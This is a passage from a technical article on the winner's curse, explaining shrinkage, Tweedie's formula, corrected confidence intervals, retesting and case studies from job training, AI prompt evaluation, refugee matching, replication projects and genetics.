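where x is the candidate's score, m is the average true value of the group, s is the spread of true values and e is the spread of the noise. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves every score towards the group's average.

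Shrinkage changes the scores but keeps their ranking if all of them are equally noisy. If some are noisier than others, it can also change which candidate comes first. Suppose a laboratory measures by how many percentage points each of ten new methods improves on its baseline. It tests five methods on many questions, with a noise of 1 point, and the other five on few questions, with a noise of 3 points.

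| Method | Measured gain | Noise | Reliability | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| B | 4.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| C | 2.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| D | 1.5 | 3 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| E | 1.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| F | 1.0 | 3 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| G | −0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.2 |
| H | −1.5 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| I | −2.0 | 1 | 0.80 | −1.4 |
| J | −3.0 | 3 | 0.31 | −0.2 |

Method A has the highest score by 3 points, but B has the higher corrected gain. The laboratory should choose B if it has to choose now, although A still has a 38% chance of being better.

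The laboratory doesn't know m and s in advance, but it can estimate them from the ten scores. The average score, 1.0, is the estimate of m. The variance of the scores is 9.0, and the average noise variance is 5.0 (half the methods have a noise variance of 1 and the other half 9). Subtracting 5.0 from 9.0 gives an estimate of 4.0 for s², so the estimate of s is 2 points. This approach is called empirical Bayes because the analyst uses the data to estimate the prior (the distribution of true values assumed before seeing a candidate's score).

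With only ten scores, the estimate of 4.0 for s² has a standard error of about 4.6, and A would have the higher corrected gain if the true s² were above 7. The subtraction can also give a negative number, when the scores vary less than expected from noise alone. The usual response is to set s to zero, which makes every candidate's corrected score equal to the group's average.

### Tweedie's formula

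The shrinkage formula assumes that true values follow a normal distribution. Tweedie's formula drops this assumption and needs only normal noise of a known size:

E[μ|x] = x + σ² · (d/dx) log f(x).

Here x is a candidate's score, μ is its true value, and E[μ|x] is the average true value of all candidates with that score. The noise has variance σ² (e² in the formula above). The density of scores at x is f(x), which includes all candidates, not just winners, and d/dx is the derivative with respect to x.

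Above the bulk of the scores, higher scores are rarer than lower ones, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. A candidate that scores x may be a worse one that had good luck or a better one that had bad luck, and good luck is more likely if worse candidates are more common. For example, if the density halves with every additional point and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the formula lowers the estimate by ln 2, or about 0.7 points.

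The proof is short. Let g(μ) be the density of true values and p the density of the noise, so that f(x) = ∫ g(μ) p(x − μ) dμ. For normal noise, the slope of p(x − μ) with respect to x is p(x − μ)·(μ − x)/σ². Putting this inside the integral gives

f′(x) = f(x) · (E[μ|x] − x)/σ²,

and rearranging it gives Tweedie's formula.

When true values are normal, the slope of log f is −(x − m)/(s² + σ²), and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage, which removes the same share of every lead. That share is half when the true values are as spread out as the noise. When true values have a power-law tail with index α, the slope at high scores is about −(α + 1)/x, so the correction is about σ²(α + 1)/x and gets smaller as the score rises. With the normal noise and heavy-tailed true values from the earlier comparison of tails, the correction is 1.0 points for a lead of 3, 0.8 for a lead of 5 and 0.2 for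 a lead of 20.

An analyst who assumes normally distributed gains would cut a real 20-point breakthrough in half. Assuming heavy-tailed gains instead would keep almost all of a 20-point gain caused by a bug, because neither calculation allows for heavy-tailed noise.

In principle, an analyst can estimate f from the scores themselves and use it to calculate the right correction. Estimating f is hardest at the very top, where the winner is, because there are few or no other scores nearby from which to estimate the slope. The analyst then has to assume a shape for the tail, and that assumption largely determines the correction.

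### Why a Bayesian needs no extra correction

The shrinkage formula has no term for the number of candidates or for the fact that someone picked the highest score. The statistician Philip Dawid discussed this in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes in Bayesian inference. A Bayesian's conclusions depend on the prior and the data. As Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) explain in *Inference on Winners*, the scores determine which candidate won, so someone who has already taken all the scores into account learns nothing more from the winner's identity.

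The prior takes the place of the usual correction for selection. An analyst whose prior makes large gains rare will doubt a large score whether or not it won. An analyst with a flat prior, who considers a gain of 1,000 points as plausible as a gain of 1, would not adjust the winner's score, so the full overstatement from selection would remain.

The guarantee therefore holds only on average over true values that follow the prior. If a laboratory tests 100 methods with s = e = 1 but believes that s is 2, it will estimate the winner's lead at 2.8 points on average when the true lead is 1.8. Using the wrong prior average also biases the estimates. If new ideas average 2 points worse than the baseline and the laboratory shrinks towards zero instead of −2, its corrected gains will all be one point too high.

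Andrews and colleagues tested normal-prior empirical Bayes on a larger problem using the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates, for small areas of the United States, how children from low-income families do as adults. In each of the 50 largest commuting zones, they selected the third of areas with the highest estimates. The raw figures imply that children in these areas end up on average 12.25 percentile points higher in the income distribution than children in the areas where families with housing vouchers typically lived. In simulations based on these data, empirical Bayes reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. Its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time in some zones and over 80% in others, with lower coverage where the normal distribution fitted the true effects poorly. Its point estimates still usually had the smallest typical error of the four methods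 compared. A moderately wrong prior can therefore produce a good estimate with a very misleading margin of error.

### When the losing results are missing

A reader who knows m, s and e from elsewhere can correct the winner's score without seeing the losing scores. But estimating the prior from published results can go wrong. Suppose many laboratories each test ten methods, with s = e = 1 point and an average true gain of zero, and each publishes only its best. The published gains average 2.2 points and have a standard deviation of only 0.8, which is less than the noise. A reader using empirical Bayes would therefore conclude that all the published methods are equally good and assign each a gain of 2.2 points, although their true gains average 1.1.

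Shrinkage also fails if the laboratory selected the measurement as well as the method. If it reported each method's score from its best seed, a formula that assumes a single unbiased run won't remove the extra error. A reader who knew how results are selected for publication could model the selection directly, as Andrews and Kasy did for publication bias in 2019, but Andrews and colleagues point out that the right model is often unclear.

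### Why the usual interval fails

A 95% confidence interval for a normally distributed score extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it. Such intervals contain the true value 95% of the time for a candidate named in advance, but often much less of the time for a winner. With equally good candidates and independent normal noise, the winner is the candidate with the largest error, so its interval misses the true value whenever that error exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The interval also misses if every error is below −1.96 standard errors, but the chance of that is negligible except with very few candidates.

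| Candidates | How often the usual 95% interval contains the winner's true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 8% |

With two candidates, selection makes the winner's interval miss above the true value more often and below it less often, but the total error rate stays the same. With many candidates, nearly all the errors are intervals that lie entirely above the true value.

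A corrected interval can be held to one of two standards. Unconditional coverage means that the interval contains the winner's true value 95% of the time, averaged over which candidate wins. Conditional coverage means that, for every candidate, the interval contains the true value in 95% of the cases where that candidate wins.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, show the difference in a simulation where one candidate is truly four standard deviations better than all the others. They widened 90% intervals with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of candidates. These intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when an inferior candidate won. The usual interval never contained it in those cases. Neufeld and colleagues argue for conditional coverage because, without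 it, a policymaker who picks the wrong program is also likely to be overconfident about it.

Andrews and colleagues prefer unconditional coverage as the default because requiring conditional coverage can make intervals so wide that they are almost uninformative. In the Opportunity Atlas data, conditional intervals were about 20 percentile points wide on average, compared with 3 to 4 for their unconditional method.

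### Simultaneous, conditional and hybrid intervals

**Simultaneous** intervals are wide enough that, 95% of the time, they all contain their candidates' true values. The winner is one of the candidates, so its interval contains its true value at least that often. For 13 candidates with independent noise, this requires 2.88 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Andrews and colleagues call the winner's interval a projection interval. It works even when the winner is hard to predict, but it stays just as wide when one candidate is obviously the best.

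A widened interval also stays centered on the inflated score. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) criticize all methods of this kind for widening the interval equally on both sides when the error is mostly on one side. They simulated 100 equally good candidates and used an "oracle" method, which relied on the true values to find the narrowest symmetric intervals that would work. Even these intervals were wider on average than those from a method that corrected for the selection directly.

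**Conditional** intervals take into account that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 2.5, the winner's score could not have been below 2.5. With independent noise, the winner's score therefore follows a normal distribution truncated below 2.5. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of this truncated distribution, and it is too high exactly half the time. The ends of the 95% interval are the true values for which the observed score would be at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

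The correction depends heavily on the runner-up. The table shows a winner with a score of 3.0 and noise of one point.

| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 |

The last estimate follows from the method, though it looks absurd. A candidate with a high true value would usually clear the cutoff of 2.9 by more than 0.1, so a narrow win is evidence of a low true value. That evidence is weak, so the interval becomes very wide. Even with a runner-up at 2.5, the 95% interval runs from −4.5 to 4.8, while the usual one runs from 1.0 to 5.0. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that the average length of such intervals is infinite.

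**Hybrid** intervals, which Andrews and colleagues introduced, combine the two methods. The hybrid method allots 0.5 percentage points of the 5% error rate to a wide simultaneous interval, then applies the conditional method, restricted to true values inside that interval. This rules out estimates like −3.8. In the example with two candidates, the hybrid estimate cannot fall below about zero. When the winner is far ahead, the hybrid interval is close to the usual one. However, the hybrid method guarantees only unconditional coverage, and its estimate is too high between 49.75% and 50.25% of the time instead of exactly half.

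### The JOBSTART experiment

JOBSTART was a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States between 1985 and 1988. At the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, participants earned $6,547 more than the control group over the third and fourth years. The gain at the next-best site was $2,093, and at several sites participants earned less than the control group. The Department of Labor then tried the San Jose model at 12 other sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group. At the four sites that followed the model most closely, they earned $1,556 less.

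The winner's curse was an obvious possible explanation. Andrews and colleagues simulated experiments like JOBSTART, with true differences between sites set to a plausible size. The winning site's estimate was too high 85% to 90% of the time, typically by nearly $2,000, and the usual 95% interval contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

But when they applied their corrections to the actual results, very little changed.

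| Method | San Jose estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | $6,547 | $3,615 to $9,479 |
| Conditional | $6,544 | $3,485 to $9,478 |
| Simultaneous | $6,547 | $2,232 to $10,862 |
| Hybrid | $6,545 | $3,420 to $9,538 |

San Jose was about three standard errors ahead of the runner-up, so the cutoff removes hardly any of the distribution. Andrews and colleagues also forecast the replication's results, assuming the effect was the same as in San Jose. The 95% hybrid forecast was a gain of $2,531 to $10,529 for all 12 sites and $520 to $12,556 for the four faithful ones, but both actual results were losses. They conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the disappointing results, and that San Jose probably had advantages the other sites lacked, such as close ties to local employers.

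The original report did not give standard errors for each site, so they had to be reconstructed from other figures. The two results would be compatible only if the standard errors were at least 1.72 times the reconstructed values. With standard errors that large, the San Jose result would not have been significant at the 1% level, but the original report said it was.

Applied to the same table, shrinkage gives an estimate of about $2,950 for San Jose, less than half the conditional estimate. The variance of the 13 estimates, minus the average noise variance, implies that true effects vary between sites with a standard deviation of about $1,160. San Jose's estimate then has a reliability of 0.38, so shrinkage keeps only 38% of its distance from the average of $776.

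The two estimates differ because the conditional method makes no assumption about how effects vary between sites, while normal shrinkage assumes a normal prior. Under that prior, an effect of $6,547 is five standard deviations from the average and so nearly impossible. The prior looks doubtful here because, without San Jose, the other 12 estimates vary less than expected from noise alone, which suggests a group of sites with similar small effects and one exception. A heavy-tailed prior would fit this pattern better and shrink the San Jose estimate less. The San Jose center also had large positive effects in a separate trial with single mothers, which makes the larger estimate more plausible than the shrunken one.

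The choice only partly affects the conclusion about the replication. If the true effect in San Jose was about $2,950, the result for all 12 new sites is still 2.5 standard errors too low, but the result for the four faithful sites is only 1.6 too low, which could be chance.

The correction can also be large. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, applied it to an experiment in which a charity offered to match donations on various terms. The corrected estimates for the best-performing offer were below the lower end of the usual 95% interval.

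### The zoom correction

The hybrid method assumes that scores are approximately normal and that the analyst knows or can estimate the variances and correlations of their noise. Zrnic and Fithian looked for methods with weaker assumptions. In their *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2024), the analyst first uses a small part of the error rate to exclude candidates that had no realistic chance of winning, then computes simultaneous intervals for the rest. If this excludes 97 of 100 candidates, the correction is about as large as it would be for three.

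The zoom correction, from Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), does this without splitting the error rate. It tests each possible true value for the winner and keeps those compatible with the scores.

1. Assume that the winner's true value is t. Place each rival's true value a third of the way from its score to t, or at t if its score is higher than t.
2. Ignore any error in a rival's score that is smaller than half the gap between its assumed true value and t.
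3. Find the radius r that the largest remaining error, including the winner's own, exceeds only 5% of the time.
4. Keep t if it is within r of the winner's score.

Rivals far below t add little to r because their errors are rarely large enough to count. The method works with any correlation between candidates and doesn't need normal noise, as long as the analyst has a limit on how often large errors occur. This suits it to AI benchmarks, where models share many of their mistakes in ways that are hard to describe exactly.

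The flexibility makes the zoom interval wider than necessary when one candidate is clearly ahead. Suppose ten candidates have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of one point, and the winner scores 8 while all the others score 0. The usual interval, 6.0 to 10.0, needs almost no correction, and the conditional method returns practically the same one. The simultaneous interval is 5.2 to 10.8. The four steps give a zoom interval of 5.2 to 10.0, which has the usual upper limit but the simultaneous interval's lower limit. The lower limit gets close to the usual one only when the lead reaches about 12 points.

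### Selecting with a little randomness

In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) aim for conditional coverage without the enormous intervals by changing how the winner is selected. A computer draws the winner at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score, instead of always taking the top score. A candidate far ahead is almost certain to win, while two candidates in a near tie have similar chances.

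The randomness helps because a narrow win no longer depends on a sharp cutoff. The analyst knows the exact probability of selecting each candidate for any set of scores, and can use it to correct the interval. The user chooses a limit, q, on the average loss in score, measured in standard deviations of the scores. To stay below that limit, the method sets its "temperature", which controls the amount of randomness, to q divided by the logarithm of the number of candidates.

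In an example with normal data, the randomized choice was nearly as good as taking the top scores, and the ordinary conditional intervals were almost six times as long as the new ones. The new intervals were also shorter than zoom intervals, which did not achieve conditional coverage. Bakshi and colleagues mention model leaderboards as a possible use. But the method must be in place before selection, so it cannot correct a record a laboratory has already announced after taking the plain maximum.

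### Which method suits which question

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. They measured the difference between treatments by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. Cross-fitting, which selects on one part of the data and estimates on another, was the best method for estimating the winner's true value with little bias when d was between 0 and 0.5. At d = 0.8, the uncorrected score was best for this purpose because the better treatment nearly always won. A bootstrap correction was best for estimating the value of the truly best treatment at d = 0.2 and 0.5. This method redraws the data many times to estimate how much selection inflates the maximum, then subtracts that amount. The uncorrected averages were best for choosing a treatment at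 every d tested.

Some of the more sophisticated methods also had drawbacks in their simulations. The best settings for bootstrap methods changed with the size of the effect, and hybrid intervals were wider than necessary. Berman and colleagues propose another type of interval, based on empirical likelihood, that reached its stated coverage in all their scenarios.

Removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. A company comparing a new version with a well-tested old one may therefore no longer get a clear answer, even if the new version is better.

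For research results, the choice depends mainly on the question and on which losing scores are available.

| Question | Suitable method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which method should we use next? | The highest score if noise is equal, the highest shrunken estimate if it is not | All scores and their noise |
| How good is the winner likely to be? | Shrinkage, or Tweedie's formula with many candidates | A credible prior, or enough losing scores to estimate one |
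| How uncertain is the score of whichever method tops the list? | Hybrid interval, or zoom if the errors are related in unknown ways | All scores that could have won, and the size of their noise |
| How good is this particular method, given that it won? | Conditional interval | The runner-up's score and roughly normal noise |
| Can selection alone explain a failed replication? | Conditional or hybrid forecast interval | The original scores and the size of the replication |

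A paper that reports only its best result doesn't give enough information for any of these calculations. A reader can still guess m and s from experience with similar methods, but the corrected score will be only as reliable as those guesses.

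## Testing the winner again on fresh data

Anyone who can still run the winning method can measure it again on new test items and report only the new score, which is simpler than correcting the original one.

### Why a retest is unbiased

A retest happens after the selection, so its errors, unlike those in the first scores, cannot influence which candidate wins. Whichever candidate w wins, its retest score averages its true value, μ_w. This requires only that the retest would be unbiased for a candidate named in advance and that its errors are independent of those in the selection scores. The tester does not need a prior, the losing scores or the number of candidates. With enough test items, the ordinary 95% interval around the retest score also has about 95% coverage conditional on each possible winner, without the enormous widths of the conditional method.

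The retest score has to stand alone. If a team averages it equally with the original score, half of the overstatement comes back.

The previous best method needs a retest too. It was also selected for its high score, so its published score is probably too high. Comparing a new method's retest score with that published score can make a real improvement look too small. Testing both methods on the same new questions avoids this and cancels errors common to both.

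The main drawback of a retest is that it uses up test items. For a method with a true accuracy of 70%, getting the standard error down to one percentage point takes 2,100 new questions, and half a point takes 8,400. A small retest, such as the 64 held-out items that Hu and Tang used to check their self-improvement loops, removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. Items set aside for a retest also cannot be used in the search.

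### Dividing a test budget

Suppose a laboratory has 100 methods and can collect 20,000 answers, each from one method to one question. The methods' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and their errors are independent. If the laboratory uses half of the answers for the search, each method answers 100 questions and its score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The top scorer then appears 12.5 points better than the average method but is actually only 2.0 points better.

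The table compares four ways to spend the budget, using the normal model.

| Plan | True lead of the chosen method | Overstatement of its reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 answers per method, no retest | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 answers per method, then 10,000 for the top scorer | 2.0 | 0 |
| 100 answers per method, then 2,000 for each of the top five, and report the best retest | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 answers per method, then 1,500 for each of the top five, then 2,500 more for the best of them | 3.4 | 0 |

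If the laboratory retests one finalist, it learns that method's accuracy to within about half a point. But the search is smaller, so the finalist's true lead is 0.6 points less than it would be without a retest.

Retesting five finalists leads to a much better method. The first round measures each method so imprecisely that the finalists' true accuracies are still uncertain by 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 before the search. A retest with 2,000 answers has noise of only 1.0 points, which is small enough to distinguish most of them.

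However, choosing the best of five retests is another selection, and it brings back a smaller winner's curse. The normal formula gives the overstatement if e is 1.0, s is 1.8 and κ₅ is 1.16:

1.0²/√(1.8² + 1.0²) × 1.16 ≈ 0.6.

This bias is far below the 10.5 points from the first round because there are fewer candidates and much less noise. A final measurement of the chosen finalist removes the remaining bias but reduces the true lead by about 0.1 points.

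Retesting five finalists would help less if the first round had already separated the methods well. If questions are scarce but answers are easy to collect, researchers can retest all the finalists on the same questions, which also cancels the errors they share.

Sometimes nobody can collect new data, and only p-values are available. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. In *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, Perry and Witten (2026) split each p-value, p, into two parts. The default version draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and uses √p as one part and √p·U as the other. A coin toss decides which part is for selection and which is for testing the winner. If there is no real effect, the two parts are independent, so picking the result with the smallest selection part does not distort its test.

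This weakens the test. A more powerful version compares the winner's full p-value with a stricter limit. At the 5% level, the p-value must be below 0.0025 or below 5% of the smallest selection part among the rivals, whichever limit is higher. Neither version adds a new measurement, so any flaw in the original experiment remains.

### How SIREN reports a tuned model

Developers searching for a good language model prompt often end up with a shortlist. If they test the whole shortlist on one set of questions and report the top score, they have selected again. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a procedure that repeatedly separates selection from measurement within the same set of questions.

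1. **Freeze the shortlist.** The search stops, and nobody changes the prompts or adds new ones. The evaluation uses questions that the search never saw.
2. **Score.** The program splits the questions at random and scores every prompt on one half. Prompts with higher scores get more weight.
3. **Measure.** It calculates the weighted average accuracy of the prompts on the other half.
4. **Repeat.** It does this for ten random splits and averages the results.

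Averaging estimates over several splits makes the result depend less on one lucky or unlucky split. When Zhang and colleagues chose the top prompt in each split, estimates from a single split differed from their target by 1.28 points on average. Averaging over ten splits reduced this error to 0.56 points.

SIREN uses weights because a tiny change in scores can change which prompt ranks first when two are nearly tied. In a simulation with near ties, 95% intervals contained their target only 89.8% of the time when the program always chose the top prompt, and 93.7% to 96.0% when it used weights.

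To calculate an interval, SIREN gives every question a random weight and repeats this 2,000 times. The calculation accounts for each question's effect on both the measured accuracy and the prompts' weights. In another simulation, ignoring the effect on the prompts' weights lowered coverage to as little as 91.7%.

These intervals cover the uncertainty from drawing a different set of evaluation questions, but not from running the search again, because the shortlist stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues repeated one search ten times on law questions and compared the accuracy of the prompts it chose with the original shortlist's weighted accuracy. The difference was −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to 1.9, so they could not show that the two accuracies were equivalent.

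The intervals also apply to a developer who picks a prompt at random according to the weights. In the main experiments the weights are nearly equal, with a prompt at 40% accuracy getting only about 10% more weight than one at 30%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the average accuracy of the shortlist. A developer who plans to use the top prompt needs an estimate of that prompt's accuracy instead.

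The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, eleven open-weight models, four search budgets and two search methods (random search and DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts). For each of the 176 combinations, the researchers asked whether the tuned prompts were better than the default. They determined the correct answer from the average of 100,000 random splits, using SIREN's weighting.

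| Questions and search method | Top score minus the reference | Correct verdicts from the top score | Correct verdicts from SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.1 points | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.4 points | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.9 points | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.0 points | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

For example, the model Yi-1.5 answered 19.6% of the mathematics questions correctly with the default prompt. After one DSPy search, the top score was 21.4%, but SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, the same as the reference, so tuning appeared to make the model slightly worse.

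Much of this disagreement has little to do with the winner's curse, because the best prompt on a shortlist is usually better than the average one, and the top score should therefore exceed a reference close to the average. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with a target that matched how it chose a prompt. The top score was then only 0.22 points too high on average, and both methods gave the right verdict in 165 of the 176 cases.

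That second figure is probably too low. The calculation drew its "fresh" questions from the recorded ones and treated each prompt's recorded score as its true value, so it left out any luck a prompt had on the whole set. In effect it measured regret, and Berman and colleagues showed that average overstatement is at least as large as average regret.

A simulation with 500 questions and equally good prompts shows the curse more clearly. As the shortlist grew from one prompt to 50, the average error of the top score rose from −0.1 to 4.3 points. With 50 prompts, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, it was too high. Intervals centered on SIREN's estimate contained the true value about 95% of the time.

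### What a retest cannot fix

A retest does not help readers if laboratories publish it only when it succeeds. Suppose many laboratories retest methods that each have a true gain of one point, and the retests have noise with a standard deviation of one point. If the laboratories publish only statistically significant gains, here those above 1.96 points, 17% of the retests appear in print. Their average gain is 2.5 points. The published gains are therefore biased upward, even though each retest is unbiased before this selection. A laboratory can prevent this by committing in advance to publish the result whatever it is.

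New test items also do not correct a flaw they share with the old ones. If a grader gives long answers higher scores, it will do so in both halves of a randomly split test. Suppose the true values of 100 methods have a standard deviation of one point. Each score also includes an error that repeats in every test and noise that does not, each with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner leads the average method by 4.3 points on the first test and 2.9 on the retest, but its true lead is 1.4, so the retest removes only half of the overstatement.

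The winner's true value may also change after the retest, which measures performance only under the conditions in which it is run. A new website feature may attract attention only while it is unfamiliar. A training program may work in one city but fail elsewhere, as may have happened when the San Jose model from JOBSTART was tried at other sites.

### When sample splitting fails

Persistent errors are a particular problem when nobody can observe the outcome of the selected option. A resettlement agency, for example, knows whether a refugee found work in the city it sent them to, but not whether they would have found work elsewhere. Researchers often use a model to predict the missing outcomes. They choose the assignments with the best predictions, then use a model to estimate how much these assignments would help.

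*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identifies 55 papers of this general kind published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. All but two used a model for the final evaluation, and 35 used exactly the same model that had been used to choose the policy. Only four trained the evaluation model on separate data.

Even separate data can fail to correct an overestimate. One of the paper's examples has a treatment whose dose runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the benefit rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99 and then falls to zero at a dose of 1. Researchers have unlimited data on randomly assigned doses and fit a straight line through zero. The line has a typical error of only about 6, but it keeps rising after the true benefit starts to fall. They therefore choose a dose of 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 but the true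 benefit is zero. If they fit a second line to separate data, they get the same line, which again predicts 99.5.

A more flexible model can also fail. In another example, an agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A. Refugees differ in a characteristic x, such as education, which has the same effect in both cities, so moving people has no benefit. The data include too few refugees in A to estimate the effect separately for each city. Regularization, a standard technique that keeps a model's coefficients small, therefore attributes half of the effect to x in general and half to x in city B only. As a result, the model predicts that people with a low x will do better in A.

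If x follows a standard normal distribution, the false average benefit is b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b. Sample splitting removes errors that change from sample to sample, but it doesn't remove this one. Models trained on separate samples make nearly the same error, so checking one against the other won't reveal it. This can happen even if the model is able to represent the truth and its average prediction error on the historical data is very small.

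Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place another 1,000. Improvement was impossible in this simulation because a person's chance of work depended on the person and on the location, but no location suited one person better than another. With the type of model used in an influential 2018 study, the estimated gain in employment was still about 60%. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

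Retraining the evaluation model on resampled versions of the original data reduced the false gain for one type of model, but the gain was still large. Resampling did not help at all for a simpler type. The simulation did not use wholly separate data for evaluation, so the evidence against a clean split comes from the mathematical examples.

Inverse probability weighting does not use the model. It counts only refugees who went to the location that the new policy would have chosen for them, and gives more weight to matches that were less likely. The estimate is unbiased if the original assignment was random with known probabilities. But with 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match, so the estimate is very noisy.

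A policy may still be useful even if the method used to evaluate it fails. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism privately to the researchers who had published the estimates. In response, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, estimated the gains again with inverse probability weighting and related methods. The estimates remained similar in size, and most were statistically significant.

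An AI benchmark with a correct answer key does not have this problem, because testers observe each method's answers directly. The problem can return when the same AI model grades the answers in both the search and the retest.

### Replications in psychology and social science

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could, and samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the reported effects. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

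Camerer and co-authors (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals on average. They found a significant effect in the same direction in 13 experiments, or 62%. Across all 21, the average effect was about half the original size.

Both projects reported every replication, including the failures, so publication bias does not affect the new results. It probably affects the original results, because journals had accepted significant findings almost exclusively.

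Publication bias alone could have produced the whole decline if the original studies were small and noisy, but it is a poor explanation if they were not. When studies have a 25% chance of detecting a real effect, their significant results are on average about twice the true effect. With an 80% chance, they are only about 13% too high.

Researchers can also select on noise before they submit a paper, by trying several outcomes or analyses and writing up the one that worked best. The two projects cannot show how much of the decline comes from researchers' choices and how much from journals' choices.

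In the 13 experiments that Camerer and co-authors replicated successfully, the average effect was about three quarters of the original, while in the other eight it was close to zero. This suggests that some published effects were real but exaggerated and others were false. However, sorting the experiments by their new results also selects on noise, so the average effect is slightly overstated in the successful group and slightly understated in the other.

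The true effect may also differ between settings, because a replication may recruit people from another country or take place years later. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the characteristics of the research teams did. Selection on noise would produce this pattern, since weak results are more likely to be lucky ones, but the pattern does not rule out differences between settings. Each finding in these comparisons was replicated only once, and separating real differences from luck would require several replications of the same finding in different places.

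### Discovery and replication in genetics

The comparison is cleaner in genetics because the selection step is visible. A genome-wide association study can test a million or more genetic variants for a link to a disease or trait. Researchers usually keep only variants with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which requires an estimate at least about 5.5 standard errors from zero. They then test these variants in new people. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* notes that the estimated effects tend to be smaller in the second group.

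How much smaller depends on how close the true effect is to the threshold.

| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of passing the threshold | Average overstatement if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 47% |
| 5.5 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

A study of the skin disease psoriasis shows this pattern. The researchers tested 480,000 genetic variants in 1,350 patients and 1,400 other people, then retested variants in 5,000 patients and 5,000 others. *The projack* compares the two sets of results for ten of the most significant variants, using the odds ratio, which is 1 if a variant has no link to the disease. All ten odds ratios were closer to 1 in the second group, though the largest, 2.78, shrank comparatively little.

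Publication bias probably explains less of the decline here than in psychology, because the researchers report the number of variants they tested and the threshold, and the same paper often includes the replication. Palmer and Pe'er studied a much larger collection in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*. According to *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, they examined 100 published studies of quantitative traits and found that the winner's curse was a key reason significant results failed to replicate. Their correction made the replication rates easier to explain, but it reduced the estimated effects too much, especially in small samples.

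A real effect can also fail to replicate because the second sample is too small. If researchers expect an effect of four standard errors in the replication, they expect a 98% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. If the first estimate was inflated and the true effect is only two standard errors, the chance is 52%, so nearly half of such replications would miss a real effect.

Researchers can check whether selection explains failures to replicate by correcting each effect for the winner's curse, calculating its chance of replicating, and adding up the chances to get the expected number of replications. If far fewer variants replicate than expected, something else must be wrong. *Genome-wide association study of cerebellar volume provides insights into heritable mechanisms* used this approach for 37 variants. However, its correction used both the original and replication estimates,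 so the expected number was not fully independent of the replication results.

Replications can also fail because of differences between the patients and the healthy people they are compared with. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* lists poorly chosen control groups, differences in ancestry, and laboratories that process the two groups' samples differently. It adds that, in reviews of failed replications, most failures were due to false positives. When a false positive arises by chance, the result was selected entirely because of noise.

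### Features launched after online experiments

Online companies face a related problem when they add up gains from many experiments. They launch the features with significant gains and may then report the sum as their total progress. Lee and Shen (2018) studied this problem at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse*. According to the summary in *MUSE* (2025), adding up only the significant results inflates the total, and Lee and Shen propose estimators that correct for this.

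Suppose feature i has a true gain μᵢ and its measurement has normal noise with standard deviation eᵢ. The company launches the feature if its measured gain exceeds cᵢ. The total is then too high on average by

Σ eᵢ·φ((cᵢ − μᵢ)/eᵢ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The sum includes every feature the company tested, because any of them could have been launched by luck.

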